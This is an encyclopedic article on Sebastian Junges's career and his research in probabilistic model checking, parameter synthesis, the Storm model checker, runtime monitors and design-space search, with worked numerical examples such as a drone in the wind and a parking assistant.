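# Sebastian Junges: career and research in probabilistic verification and safe reinforcement learning

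## Career, present post and the models behind the work

Sebastian Junges is a computer scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, who develops algorithms that calculate how likely a system is to fail when its behaviour is uncertain. Junges describes the subject on the home page *Sebastian Junges* as the analysis of autonomous systems and critical infrastructure. Most of the work uses mathematical models that represent the uncertainty explicitly, usually as probabilities, so that engineers can calculate the risk of a crash before switching on the real system. Junges also applies these methods to machines that learn by trial and error, using shields, which are components that block or replace a learning agent's unsafe actions. Junges's published views on AI safety concern these shields.

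### Education and posts

Junges earned a bachelor's degree in 2012 and a master's in 2015 from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, according to Junges's *CV*. An older Aachen page, *Sebastian Junges*, lists contributions to SMT-RAT, a solver for logical formulas about real numbers, beginning in 2011, and to Storm, an open-source program for analysing probabilistic models, beginning in 2014.

Junges began doctoral research in June 2015 under Joost-Pieter Katoen, who heads Aachen's chair for Software Modeling and Verification. In October 2017, Junges also joined UnRAVeL, a research training group. In February 2020, Junges defended the thesis, *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, with honours and joined Sanjit Seshia's Learn and Verify group at the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral researcher, staying until August 2021.

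Junges has been an assistant professor in Radboud's Software Science group since September 2021, with tenure according to his CV. He appears to hold the same rank in December 2026. His Radboud University profile, *Dr J.S.L. Junges (Sebastian)*, lists him as an assistant professor, and the Dutch version, *dr. J.S.L. Junges (Sebastian)*, uses the equivalent title, "universitair docent". The group's announcements in Radboud University's *News* (2026) include Bernard van Gastel's promotion to associate professor and Robbert Krebbers's appointment as professor that year, but no new rank for Junges. He teaches automated reasoning, object-oriented programming and model checking, and sits on a university committee for gender, diversity and inclusion.

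### Grants

In Nijmegen Junges has won three grants from NWO, the Dutch research council, worth 690,000 euros together.

| Project | Funder and scheme | Amount | Years | Named partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMiSe | NWO, Veni | €280,000 | 2023–2026 | None |
| StormAE | NWO, Open Science Fund | €50,000 | 2023 round | Joost-Pieter Katoen and Tim Quatmann (Aachen), Matthias Volk (Eindhoven) |
| FuRoRe | NWO, ENW-M | €360,000 | 2024–2028 | None |

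The Veni is a grant for excellent researchers who have recently finished a doctorate, according to VERSEN (2023), the Dutch association for software engineering. It funds Junges's work on algorithms that compare very many candidate designs of a system, under the full title Symbolic Probabilistic Model Checking with Massive Design Spaces (project page, *Promise*). StormAE, "Storm for Almost Everyone", was one of 30 projects in its round and pays for better interfaces, documentation and teaching material. In Radboud University's *NWO Open Science Fund for model checker STORM*, Junges explained that these were needed because Storm's developers had intended it for experts in model checking, but researchers in fields from biology to physics then took it up.

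FuRoRe stands for Fundamentals of Robust Runtime Monitoring, according to its project page, *Furore*. The project concerns programs that watch a running system and raise an alarm when the risk is too high. In Radboud University's *NWO-M subsidy for research on control mechanism of autonomous systems*, Junges gave the example of a parking assistant whose camera wrongly detects obstacles in the rain. The assistant has to warn the driver in time without beeping constantly. NWO approved sixteen applications in that funding round.

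### Awards and service

Two of Junges's papers won prizes in 2024. One, *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges, 2024), won the best paper award at CONCUR, a conference on the theory of systems with many interacting parts. The paper is about finding a single strategy that works in each of several possible worlds when the agent is not told which one it is in.

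The second prize came from ATVA (2024), a symposium on automated verification, which named *Policies Grow on Trees* a distinguished paper. In it, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) look for a small set of strategies that together handle a whole family of related models. On one benchmark, they took under 30 minutes to find 246 strategies that cover 94 million models. A naive method had covered 3.7% of the models after 24 hours.

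Junges was programme co-chair of TACAS 2026 with Guy Katz of the Hebrew University. TACAS, a conference on tools and algorithms for building and analysing systems, is one of the four conferences that make up ETAPS, which met in Turin in April 2026. Junges also served on the programme committee for the safety track of AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 he hosted a two-day meeting of 24 people on the development of Storm.

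The CV also lists membership of ELLIS, which ELLIS's *Unit Nijmegen* describes as a pan-European network of excellence in AI, built on machine learning. Membership of the local unit is an affiliation rather than a prize. According to Radboud University's *ELLIS Unit*, it is open to researchers at the university and its medical centre who work on machine learning.

### Collaborators

Most of Junges's joint work is with researchers in six places. In Aachen, Katoen and Quatmann work with Junges on Storm and on models whose exact probabilities are unknown. Roman Andriushchenko, Milan Češka and Filip Macák, at Brno University of Technology, work with Junges on finding good strategies and designs, and Andriushchenko has visited Nijmegen repeatedly. Bettina Könighofer, Roderick Bloem and Stefan Pranger, at Graz University of Technology, wrote an overview of shields with Junges and Nils Jansen that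 appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2025.

Ufuk Topcu, at the University of Texas at Austin, has been a co-author since at least 2016, when Topcu and Junges published a paper with Jansen, Katoen and Christian Dehnert on safety constraints for learning agents. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) cites that paper and Junges's main joint work with Seshia in Berkeley, a 2020 paper on how an agent with incomplete information can reach a goal with certainty. Jansen is Junges's closest collaborator in Nijmegen, and they have written papers together on nearly every subject in this list. Since 2023 Jansen has held a chair at Ruhr University Bochum and kept a part-time post at Radboud. Jurriaan Rot, also in Nijmegen, works with Junges on algorithms that infer a model of a system by testing it.

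### The models: a drone in the wind

A simple model of a drone carrying a parcel across a town in light wind could have four states: on course, off course, parcel delivered, and crashed. If the drone always flies in the same way, a Markov chain is enough to model it. A Markov chain has a fixed probability of moving from each state to the next.

A drone that can vary its speed needs a Markov decision process, or MDP. This is a Markov chain in which an agent chooses an action in each state, and the action sets the probabilities of the next state. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

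| State | Action | Delivered | Back on course | Drifted | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On course | Fast | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| On course | Slow | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drifted | Fast | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Drifted | Slow | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's next action, such as "always fly slowly". The choice may be random and may depend on what has happened so far. Each policy has a reachability probability, the probability that a run of the model ever enters a given set of states, in this case the crash. Probabilistic model checking uses an algorithm to determine whether a Markov model meets a stated requirement, for example that some policy keeps the crash probability below 10%.

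To answer that, one needs the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve. Write x(s) for this value when the drone starts in state s, and P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Then:

x(s) = min over actions a of ( sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) )

with x = 1 in the bad states, and x = 0 in states from which some policy avoids the bad states for certain. In words, the risk now is the average of the risks at the next step, provided the agent picks the action that makes this average smallest.

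For the drone, x(crashed) = 1 and x(delivered) = 0, which leaves two unknowns:

x(on course) = min( 0.1 + 0.1 · x(drifted), 0.5 · x(drifted) )

x(drifted) = min( 0.3, 0.1 + 0.9 · x(on course) )

With slow flight in both states, substituting the second line into the first gives x(on course) = 0.05 + 0.45 · x(on course), so x(on course) = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11, or about 9.1%, and x(drifted) = 2/11, or about 18.2%. Flying fast would raise these to 11.8% on course and 30% after drifting, so the equations hold and the 10% requirement is met.

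The best speed on course depends on the speed chosen after drifting. If the drone flies fast after drifting, fast is also better on course, at 13% against 15%. If it slows down after drifting, slow is better on course too, at 9.1% against 12.1%. With two states and two actions, all four combinations are easy to try. With 50 states there are more than a quadrillion, but the equation makes it unnecessary to try them all.

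The method fails without the condition about x = 0. If the drone had a third action on course, hovering, which left it where it was, the first equation would gain the option x(on course) itself, and every value from 0 to 1/11 would solve the system. The right answer would be 0, because the battery in this model is endless and a drone that hovers for ever never crashes. Model checkers therefore begin by analysing the graph of states to find those where the probability is exactly 0 or 1, before they do any arithmetic, as the survey *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) explains. The example also shows why an engineer would seldom ask for safety alone, since the safest drone here never delivers anything.

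For larger models, the usual method is value iteration, which starts with 0 for all the unknowns and repeatedly feeds the results back into the equations. For the drone without the hovering action, the value on course climbs from 0 to 5%, then 7.25%, and reaches 8.3% after six rounds, approaching 9.1% from below. Anyone who stopped after six rounds would wrongly conclude that the drone meets a limit of 9%, so researchers have developed variants that guarantee the accuracy of the result. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that Junges co-wrote, covers the whole procedure in Storm, from writing the model in Python to extracting the policy.

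Requirements can be more complicated than "never crash". An operator may want the drone to keep returning to its charging station for as long as it runs. The model checker then translates the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that tracks a run's progress towards satisfying it, and analyses the automaton and the MDP together. According to the survey, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP, but in general doubly exponentially with the length of the requirement. Even polynomial growth is a problem because MDPs get large quickly. For example, modelling a drone with 10,000 possible positions, 20 battery levels and 5 wind speeds already takes a million states.

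### When the agent cannot see the state

So far, the drone has always had access to its state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only observations, such as sensor readings, and not the state.

Suppose the wind may be light or strong, and the drone has no wind gauge. In strong wind, fast flight works as before, but slow flight on course leads to drifting with probability 0.8, and slow flight after drifting ends in a crash half the time. Always flying slowly, the best policy in light wind, has a crash probability of two thirds in strong wind. The best policy in strong wind is always flying fast, which has a crash probability of 13%. A drone with a gauge could use the best policy for each wind and have a crash probability of 9.1% in light wind and 13% in strong wind, but without a gauge the best guarantee that holds in both is 13%. A policy with memory can sometimes recover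 part of what is lost by not having a gauge, because repeated drifting is evidence that the wind is strong.

This drone's problem is an example of a multi-environment MDP, the subject of the CONCUR prize paper. In such a model there is a fixed list of possible worlds, and the agent does not know which one is real. VERSEN's *Best Paper Award at CONCUR'24* (2024) compares the problem to Minesweeper. Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges studied whether a single policy can satisfy an "again and again" requirement with probability 1 in every world. They proved that this question is PSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can answer it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, though it may take a very long time. For POMDPs in general the same question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. Even the simpler question of whether a policy can reach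 a goal with probability 1 takes exponential time for POMDPs in the worst case.

All the figures for the drone depend on the probabilities in the table, which are estimates. If slowing down after a drift in light wind led to a crash with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the slow policy would have a risk of 16.7%. The best policy would change to flying fast, and even that would have a risk of 13%, above the 10% limit.

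## Aachen, 2015–2020: verifying systems whose probabilities are unknown

When the drone in the wind always flies slowly, it meets its 10% limit only if the probability of a crash after drifting is below 1/9, or about 0.111. The estimate of 0.1 leaves almost no room for error, but a model checker that treats it as exact will report that the drone meets the limit.

Junges's main work in Aachen, alongside the first papers on safe reinforcement learning, was on calculating with probabilities that nobody knows exactly. Such probabilities are common. *Parameter synthesis for Markov models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of component failure rates, which engineers may not know early in a design, and the share of packets that a wireless channel loses. Junges's doctoral thesis, *Parameter synthesis in Markov models* (2020), covers the subject in 371 pages. Reviewers of the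 group's initial paper called the topic "a fun problem that is unlikely to ever result in practical advancements", according to *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022).

### Three questions about an unknown probability

In a parametric Markov model, the transition probabilities are formulas, such as p, 1 − p or p · q, over unknown parameters. Giving every parameter a value produces an ordinary Markov chain or MDP, so a single parametric model covers infinitely many ordinary ones. The same parameter can appear in many states. For example, if a device makes every attempt to send a message over the same radio channel, one parameter can represent the unknown probability of success for every attempt.

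Suppose the device sends a message at most twice, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Both attempts fail with probability (1 − p)², so the device delivers the message with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². If the requirement is a delivery probability of at least 95%, researchers ask three questions about p:

| Question | Name | Answer for the message |
|---|---|---|
| Does some value meet the requirement? | Feasibility | Yes. For example, p = 0.8 gives 96%. |
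| Do all values in a given region meet it? | Verification | Yes for 0.8 to 0.9, which gives 96% to 99%. No for 0.7 to 0.9, because 0.7 gives only 91%. |
| Which regions meet it and which do not? | Partitioning | Values from about 0.776 upwards meet it, and lower values do not. |

Which question to ask depends on who or what sets the parameter. Junges's web page *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* links feasibility to parameters that a designer controls, such as the bias of a coin flip in a randomised algorithm. Verification suits parameters that the environment controls, because the system must work whatever their values. Sometimes the environment is partly predictable. If the parameters depend on wind speed and weather records show how often each speed occurs, one can estimate the probability that the system will meet its requirement on a given day.

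For the message, the formula 2p − p² is enough to answer all three questions. Software can compute such a formula for any parametric Markov chain by removing the states one at a time and replacing each route through a removed state with a direct transition. But the formula can be very large. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a chain that succeeds with probability (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), which has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out. In experiments by Junges and colleagues, the largest formula had 10,260 terms. It took about 50 minutes to compute, and only one of the 18 configurations they tried finished within the hour.

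### How hard the questions are

Junges, Tobias Winkler, Guillermo Pérez and Katoen proved that deciding whether suitable parameter values exist is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. This feasibility problem is complete for the complexity class ETR ("existential theory of the reals"), which lies between NP and PSPACE.

The proof works in both directions. It turns a feasibility question into inequalities by taking the usual equations for reachability probabilities and treating the parameters as further unknowns. An equation such as x = p · y + (1 − p) · z is then polynomial rather than linear, because it multiplies unknowns together. In the other direction, the proof rewrites a polynomial so that it has no negative coefficients and scales it down until the coefficients can serve as probabilities. A Markov chain can then pick one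 of the terms at random and take one step for each factor in it, so that it reaches its goal with a probability equal to the value of the scaled polynomial. This chain has no loops, and its parametric transitions only have probabilities of the form p and 1 − p, so the problem is hard in the worst case even for very simple models.

The number of parameters makes the problem hard. Junges showed in a 2020 paper with Christel Baier and others that, for any fixed number of parameters, an algorithm can decide feasibility for parametric Markov chains in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model.

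These results also apply to agents that cannot see the state. A memoryless policy for a POMDP must assign the same action probabilities to all states that look alike. With these probabilities as parameters, finding a good policy becomes a feasibility question about a parametric Markov chain. The same approach works for policies with limited memory once the contents of the memory are added to the state.

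Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with a satellite that can switch between 36 orbits and has to avoid collisions with probability 0.995. Their software found a policy without memory in about 20 seconds. Finding a policy with a memory of size five took five minutes, but it made the satellite's average path about half as long.

The search behind these policies starts from a guess. It replaces the polynomial equations with linear ones that are accurate close to the guess, solves those, and uses a model checker to test whether the new parameter values are actually better. If they are, they become the next guess; otherwise, the search tries again with smaller changes. It can handle hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters, but failing to find suitable values does not prove that none exist. Showing that every value in a region is safe requires another method.

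### Parameter lifting

That method is parameter lifting, which Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, introduced in a paper that Junges co-wrote. It replaces the question about infinitely many parameter values with a question about one ordinary MDP:

1. Give every state its own copy of each parameter, so that p can have one value in one state and a different value in another.
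2. In each state, replace the parameter with a choice between two actions, one for the lowest value in the region and one for the highest. Intermediate values are unnecessary, because a copy that affects only one state has its greatest and smallest effect at the ends of its range.
3. Compute the highest and lowest reachability probabilities that any policy achieves in this MDP. The true probability lies between them for every value in the region.
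4. If these bounds do not settle whether the region meets the requirement, split the region and repeat the procedure for each part.

The bounds are safe but can be loose. For example, suppose a chain must take two steps to reach its goal, the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. It succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which lies between 0.24 and 0.25 for all p from 0.4 to 0.6. After lifting, a policy can use p = 0.6 in the first state and p = 0.4 in the second, which gives 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36. The opposite choices give 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. Neither combination is possible in the real system, because p must have the same value in both states.

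Splitting the region helps because the two copies of p can then no longer differ by as much:

| Equal parts of the region from 0.4 to 0.6 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.275 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.2625 |
| True range | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Even eight parts are not enough to prove that the probability is at most 0.26. With more parameters, the number of parts soon becomes unmanageable. Halving the range of each of 15 parameters once produces 32,768 parts. Jansen and colleagues put the method's limit at roughly 15 parameters, unless the links between states matter little.

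Lifting can also answer the partitioning question. PROPhESY, a program from the Aachen group, first tests individual parameter values. It then proposes rectangles in which all values seem to be good, or all seem to be bad, and tries to verify each one. The border between good and bad values is usually a curve, which rectangles cannot match exactly, so the user specifies how much of the space they should cover, for example 95%.

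### What the experiments found

Junges and colleagues tested lifting on five kinds of system, with models of up to 1.7 million states. They compared it with two exact methods, which pass the polynomial equations to a solver for logical formulas. Three of the models show how much the results vary:

| Model | States | Parameters | Space covered by lifting | Space covered by the better exact method |
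|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit made of unreliable logic gates | 1,697,732 | 2 | 98% in 31 minutes | None in an hour |
| Five computers passing tokens around a ring | 33 | 1 | 66% in an hour | 98% in 1.3 seconds |
| Schedule for a wireless network | 52 | 8 | 12% in an hour | 32% in an hour |

Lifting did best on the largest model in the table and badly on the two small ones. In the ring, every computer that holds a token passes it on with the same probability p. Lifting ignores the fact that they share this probability, which probably explains why it covered 64% of the space within milliseconds and then almost no more. The wireless network has just 52 states, but it has eight parameters, and no method covered even a third of the space.

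For single regions, lifting was much faster than the exact methods but did not always reach an answer. For a ring of seven computers, each lifting check took about a hundredth of a second. Lifting was inconclusive for p between 0.28 and 0.35, while one exact method showed after 53 seconds that no value in that region met the requirement. Junges and colleagues therefore recommend the exact methods as a fallback.

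### Tighter bounds: the 2025 generalization

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025), with Junges as last author, reduces the number of splits by rewriting the model before lifting it. Its "big-step transformation" merges successive steps that depend on the same parameter. In the example above, the steps with probabilities p and 1 − p become a single step with probability p(1 − p). For p from 0.4 to 0.6, this formula ranges from exactly 0.24 to 0.25, so no splitting is necessary.

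The original method could not have used the merged step because it checks only the two ends of a region, and p(1 − p) is 0.24 at both ends but 0.25 in the middle. The generalized method uses interval Markov chains, in which each transition probability can lie anywhere between two limits, and calculates those limits for each formula.

The transformation can also change the order of steps. In an example from the paper, a commuter takes the bike with an unknown probability p and otherwise the bus. The bike is on time only in a favourable wind, which blows half the time, and the bus is on time in 40% of cases. If the model determines the wind first, p appears in two states. Lifting then allows the commuter to pick the worse option each time, taking the bus in a good wind and the bike in a bad one, which gives a lower bound of 20% on the probability of being on time. If the commuter chooses before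 the wind is determined, p appears only once and the bound rises to 40%, which is exact.

On a benchmark called nrp, the method with the transformation handled 100 parameters in two seconds without splitting the region, while without it the method failed to finish within an hour on a version with only five. The transformation never increased the number of parts, but on some regions of a circuit model it took more time than it saved. The switch to interval Markov chains also added time. Without the transformation, the generalized method took 1.46 times as long on average as the original.

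Heck and colleagues can verify models that earlier methods could not handle, including ones that mix unknown probabilities with yes-or-no design choices. They tested a power controller with two unknown probabilities and 16 such choices, which give 65,536 variants. Verifying all the variants together took 0.62 seconds, compared with almost 12 minutes one by one.

### Storm

Most of these methods run in the model checker Storm. Katoen's group in Aachen worked on it for five years before releasing it, according to *A STORM is Coming* (2017). Christian Hensel, Junges, Katoen, Quatmann and Volk wrote the main paper about it. The group wanted to try out new algorithms quickly and found most existing open-source model checkers too inflexible for that.

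*The Probabilistic Model Checker STORM (Extended Abstract)* (2016) describes how Storm was built around interchangeable solvers. Most questions about Markov models reduce to a few standard tasks, such as solving a system of equations. Storm defines each task once and lets the user choose the solver. This design helps with parameter lifting, where Storm first analyses a region with fast approximate arithmetic. If the region appears safe or unsafe, Storm checks the result with exact fractions, so that a rounding error cannot produce a false proof.

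The 2017 release of Storm could also read models written in the language of PRISM, an older and widely used model checker, and in JANI, a format for exchanging models between tools. It accepted probabilistic programs, Petri nets, and fault trees, which describe how component failures bring down a whole system. It lacked some of PRISM's features, including support for games between several players and questions with more than one objective. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* reports that Storm did well against the other model checkers in the first QComp, a 2019 comparison of such tools.

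According to the 2026 tutorial by Volk and colleagues, Storm now handles POMDPs, interval MDPs, parametric models and questions with several objectives. For parametric Markov chains, it can answer all three of the questions above. Users can switch between solution methods with a single setting.

The tutorial's running example is Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The model has about 22,500 states. With a fair die and the best policy, the players win with probability 63.1%. Volk and colleagues then let the probability of each face lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, rather than exactly 1/6. The best policy then guarantees a 43.2% chance of winning with the least favourable die and achieves 79.6% with the most favourable. This small uncertainty about the die affects the chance of winning far more than how well the players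 choose their fruit.

*UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026), which Junges wrote with seven co-authors, introduces a file format that makes it easier to use Storm with other tools. The format is designed for models that list every state and transition. Researchers had been exchanging these models as slow, bulky text files that often worked with only one program. Storm, PRISM and the Modest Toolset already support the format. It does not yet cover parametric models because its designers have not decided how to store formulas efficiently.

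## Berkeley and Nijmegen, from 2020: runtime monitors and the search for safe designs

Engineers use Storm to calculate risks before they switch a system on. At Berkeley, Junges began working with Seshia and Hazem Torfah, who is now at Chalmers University of Technology, to use the same kinds of model while the system is running. Alarm programs that do this are called runtime monitors, and the FuRoRe project in Nijmegen studies them. In the project's public summary, *Furore*, Junges compares them to the warning lights on a car's dashboard.

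### From sensor readings to a risk

A monitor uses a model of the system and a sequence of sensor readings to calculate how likely the system is to be in danger now. But sensors make mistakes, as a parking assistant's camera does in the rain. Junges told Radboud University that the theory for deciding when a beep is necessary was still lacking.

Suppose that 10% of parking situations are dangerous, and that the camera reports an obstacle in 80% of the dangerous situations and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 situations, 100 are dangerous, and the camera reports an obstacle in 80 of these. It also reports an obstacle in 90 of the 900 safe situations. After one report, the probability of danger is therefore 80/170, or about 47%. If the camera reports nothing, the probability falls from 10% to about 2%.

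A second report raises the 47% to 88%, provided that the camera's errors are independent. The designer can therefore choose between a quick monitor and a patient one:

| When the assistant beeps | Beeps in 100 dangerous situations | Beeps in 900 safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| After one report | 80 | 90 |
| After two reports in a row | 64 | 9 |

Waiting for the second report removes 90% of the needless beeps, but the assistant then misses 36 dangers instead of 20. Waiting helps less in the rain, because a camera that has made one false report will probably make another, so a good model would include the weather in its states.

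The situation also changes between readings. For a Markov chain, the monitor stores one probability for each state. With every new reading, it first moves these probabilities forward by one step of the chain and then corrects them in the way just shown. This method, called forward filtering, is fast.

### When the model leaves choices open

Forward filtering needs a probability for everything that can happen. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) consider a plane that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle drives near the runway. The error rates of the plane's camera may be known, but there may be no reliable probabilities for how the vehicle moves. They therefore use an MDP in which the vehicle's movements depend on actions, and the monitor has no information about the policy that chooses them.

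Each possible policy leads to a different estimate. If the danger in the parking example were 5% or 20% beforehand, depending on what another driver does, one report would raise it to 30% or 67%. A cautious monitor has to keep both figures and use the higher one. Each estimate can branch again at the next reading.

The monitor can delete any estimate that is an average of others, because it can never be the worst. This often helps a great deal, but Junges and colleagues constructed models with 2n + 1 states for which 2ⁿ estimates remain, or more than a million for 41 states. The monitor can't safely delete estimates that currently look harmless, since later readings can turn any of them into the worst one. Even rounding a small probability down to zero can cause an error of any size, because the next reading may be possible only in the state the monitor has just ruled out.

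Their alternative turns the whole question into a single reachability problem:

1. Copy every state once for each reading so far, so that a run takes exactly one step per reading.
2. Send every run that contradicts a reading back to the start.
3. After the last reading, send each state to "danger" with a probability equal to its risk, and otherwise to "safe".
4. Compute the highest probability of reaching "danger" that any policy achieves.

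Only runs that match all the readings finish, so the result is the risk given those readings. In the parking example, a run ends in danger with probability 0.08, ends safely with probability 0.09 and restarts with probability 0.83. The probability of ending in danger satisfies x = 0.08 + 0.83 · x, which gives the same 47% as before.

This algorithm takes polynomial time, although the model grows with every reading. Junges and colleagues tested it on 50 random sequences per model, with a limit of one second per reading. On a landing model with 20,232 states, filtering failed on all 50 sequences of 100 readings, while the new algorithm completed all of them. Filtering did better on a two-robot model with 377,101 states, where only a few estimates arose at a time. It completed all 50 sequences of 500 readings, while the new algorithm completed 45.

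### Faster answers

The restarts in step 2 create loops, and value iteration copes badly with loops that lead back to the start. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, found a way to do without them. To test whether the risk is above some limit λ, they compute

P(danger and these readings) − λ · P(these readings)

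and check whether the result is positive. For the parking assistant, a limit of 40% gives 0.08 − 0.4 · 0.17 = 0.012, so the risk is higher than that. A limit of 50% gives −0.005, so the risk is lower. Repeatedly halving the remaining interval leads to the exact figure. In an MDP, the algorithm looks for the policy that makes the difference as large as possible, which is an ordinary optimisation problem. Maximising the two probabilities separately would give a wrong answer, because they may need different policies.

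Češka and colleagues repeated part of the 2021 experiments, with ten sequences of 250 readings for each model. These are the average times per sequence:

| Model | 2021 program | Restarts, with new preprocessing | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane landing near a ground vehicle | 21.7 s | 6.71 s | 0.42 s |
| Robot avoiding another robot, limited view | 17.6 s | 6.62 s | 0.86 s |
| Robot with a draining battery | 3.38 s | 1.00 s | 0.29 s |
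| Robot avoiding another robot, hidden intention | 1.37 s | 0.35 s | 0.10 s |

The middle column shows that a good part of the improvement came from better preprocessing in Storm. The new method was also more accurate. In a larger test with 318 benchmarks, the restart method with ordinary computer arithmetic gave wrong results on 171, while the best version of the new method gave none, though it ran out of time on a few.

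### Monitors small enough to verify

A monitor that runs a model checker after every reading is complicated software. One aim of FuRoRe is to replace it with something smaller that works nearly as well, according to Radboud's project page, *Furore*.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) uses finite automata as monitors, which do no arithmetic while the system is running. Its simplest example is a car that can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. The sensor reads "dry" on a dry road and "icy" both on ice and off the road. The probability that the car has left the road is 10% after the readings "dry, icy" and 13/22, or 59%, after "dry, icy, icy". If the limit on this probability is 25%, the rule "raise an alarm after two icy readings in a row" gives no missed or false alarms for sequences of up to three readings, so it is a correct monitor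 for them.

For larger systems, an algorithm learns the automaton using two kinds of query. It first checks whether individual sequences of readings should raise an alarm. Once it has a candidate automaton, it checks whether the candidate is right about every sequence up to a certain length. If not, it receives a counterexample and builds a new candidate.

The question about all sequences is harder. Van der Maas and Junges proved that it is coNP-complete, so a fast algorithm for every case is unlikely to exist. They use PAYNT, a program that searches through huge numbers of candidates, to look for a sequence of readings that the monitor gets wrong.

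For the robot with the draining battery, it took six seconds to show that a monitor misses no alarm on any of about 10²² sequences of up to ten readings. The length of the sequences affects the checking time more than the size of the model does. The icy-road model has only three states, and checking it took less than a second for sequences of up to ten readings but almost 21 minutes for up to 25.

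Van der Maas and Junges also learned monitors by testing each candidate on up to 100,000 random sequences instead of verifying it. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the resulting monitor missed alarms. Verification also makes it possible to accept either answer for a range of risks. When that range was 10% to 35%, the learned monitors were two to five times smaller.

### Monitors from uncertain models

These guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are exactly right. FuRoRe is also meant to produce monitors from less precise models. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that builds such a model from simulation data. The user supplies the states and possible transitions, and the algorithm learns an interval for each probability. The more often the simulator visits a situation, the narrower its intervals become.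 The monitor reports the highest risk compatible with the intervals, so scarce data lead to more alarms.

To save data, the algorithm also computes the lowest compatible risk. Where the two are far apart, it runs more simulations of similar situations. This cut the learning time from about 220 to 110 seconds on a model of two robots, but made little difference to accuracy on a landing model.

Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities. Monitors that used a single learned number for each probability underestimated the risk on almost half the sequences in a typical benchmark, usually by a small amount. The interval monitors almost never underestimated it. In a model built to contain very rare situations, the single-number monitors sometimes rated a high risk as low. Two methods that learn from the data without a Markov model were less accurate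 than the interval monitors.

The interval monitor is guaranteed not to underestimate the risk only if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, and Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true values only as the amount of data grows without limit. When they left some state variables out of a model of the game Snakes and Ladders, the interval monitor did underestimate the risk for some sequences. On a landing model with 10,760 states, every method was far from the ideal monitor, and the run on a model twice that size did not finish within 12 hours. The interval monitors are also slower, taking 20 milliseconds per sequence on one benchmark, compared with 1.8 for monitors that use single numbers. That may be fast enough for a parking assistant, but the study used only simulated systems.

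### PAYNT: checking many designs at once

Junges and colleagues developed PAYNT through research on choosing between designs, not for monitors. Češka, Jansen, Junges and Katoen had already begun that research in *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (2019). An engineer may have to decide which hardware a car's lane assistant needs, or how large a satellite's battery should be. Every combination of such choices gives a different Markov model, so twenty yes-or-no choices give more than a million models. In the ProMiSe project, Junges aims to develop methods that analyse such "competing designs" together, and to improve PAYNT with them (*Promise*).

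For example, a delivery robot might have a camera or radar and a small or large battery, which gives four candidate designs. The probabilities here are invented. With the camera, the robot gets across a busy crossing with probability 0.95 and through a dark tunnel with probability 0.7. With radar, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.95. The rest of the trip succeeds with probability 0.9 on the small battery and 0.98 on the large one. The robot should complete its trip with a probability of at least 0.7.

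PAYNT merges the candidates into one MDP, in which every design choice becomes an action. It then computes the lowest and highest probability of success that any policy achieves:

| Candidates | Lowest | Highest | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 54% | 88% | Undecided, so split by sensor |
| Camera, either battery | 60% | 65% | Discard both |
| Radar, either battery | 73% | 79% | Accept both |

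The 88% in the first row comes from a policy that uses the camera at the crossing and radar in the tunnel. No candidate can do this, since each robot has only one sensor. The merged model drops the requirement that both states use the same sensor, just as parameter lifting drops the requirement that two copies of a parameter have the same value. The bounds are still valid because every real candidate is among the policies. If the best policy makes the same choice everywhere, it is a real design and the search can stop.

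Doing three calculations instead of four saves little work. But if the robot had ten more yes-or-no options that made little difference to its success, the same three calculations could be enough to settle all 4,096 candidates. The method works well when many candidates behave alike. In the worst case it has to keep splitting the set until it reaches individual candidates, and the general problem is NP-hard.

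PAYNT can also use one failed design to rule out others. A robot with a camera has at most a 66.5% chance of getting past both the crossing and the tunnel, whichever battery it has, so once one such design fails, PAYNT can skip the one with the other battery. *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) combined such counterexamples with the bounds on whole families. For some difficult problems, this cut the running time from a day to minutes. The 2026 work on conditional probabilities extends PAYNT to questions that depend on evidence. In one test, it analysed a family of 100 million Markov chains, based on a simple cipher, in 29 seconds.

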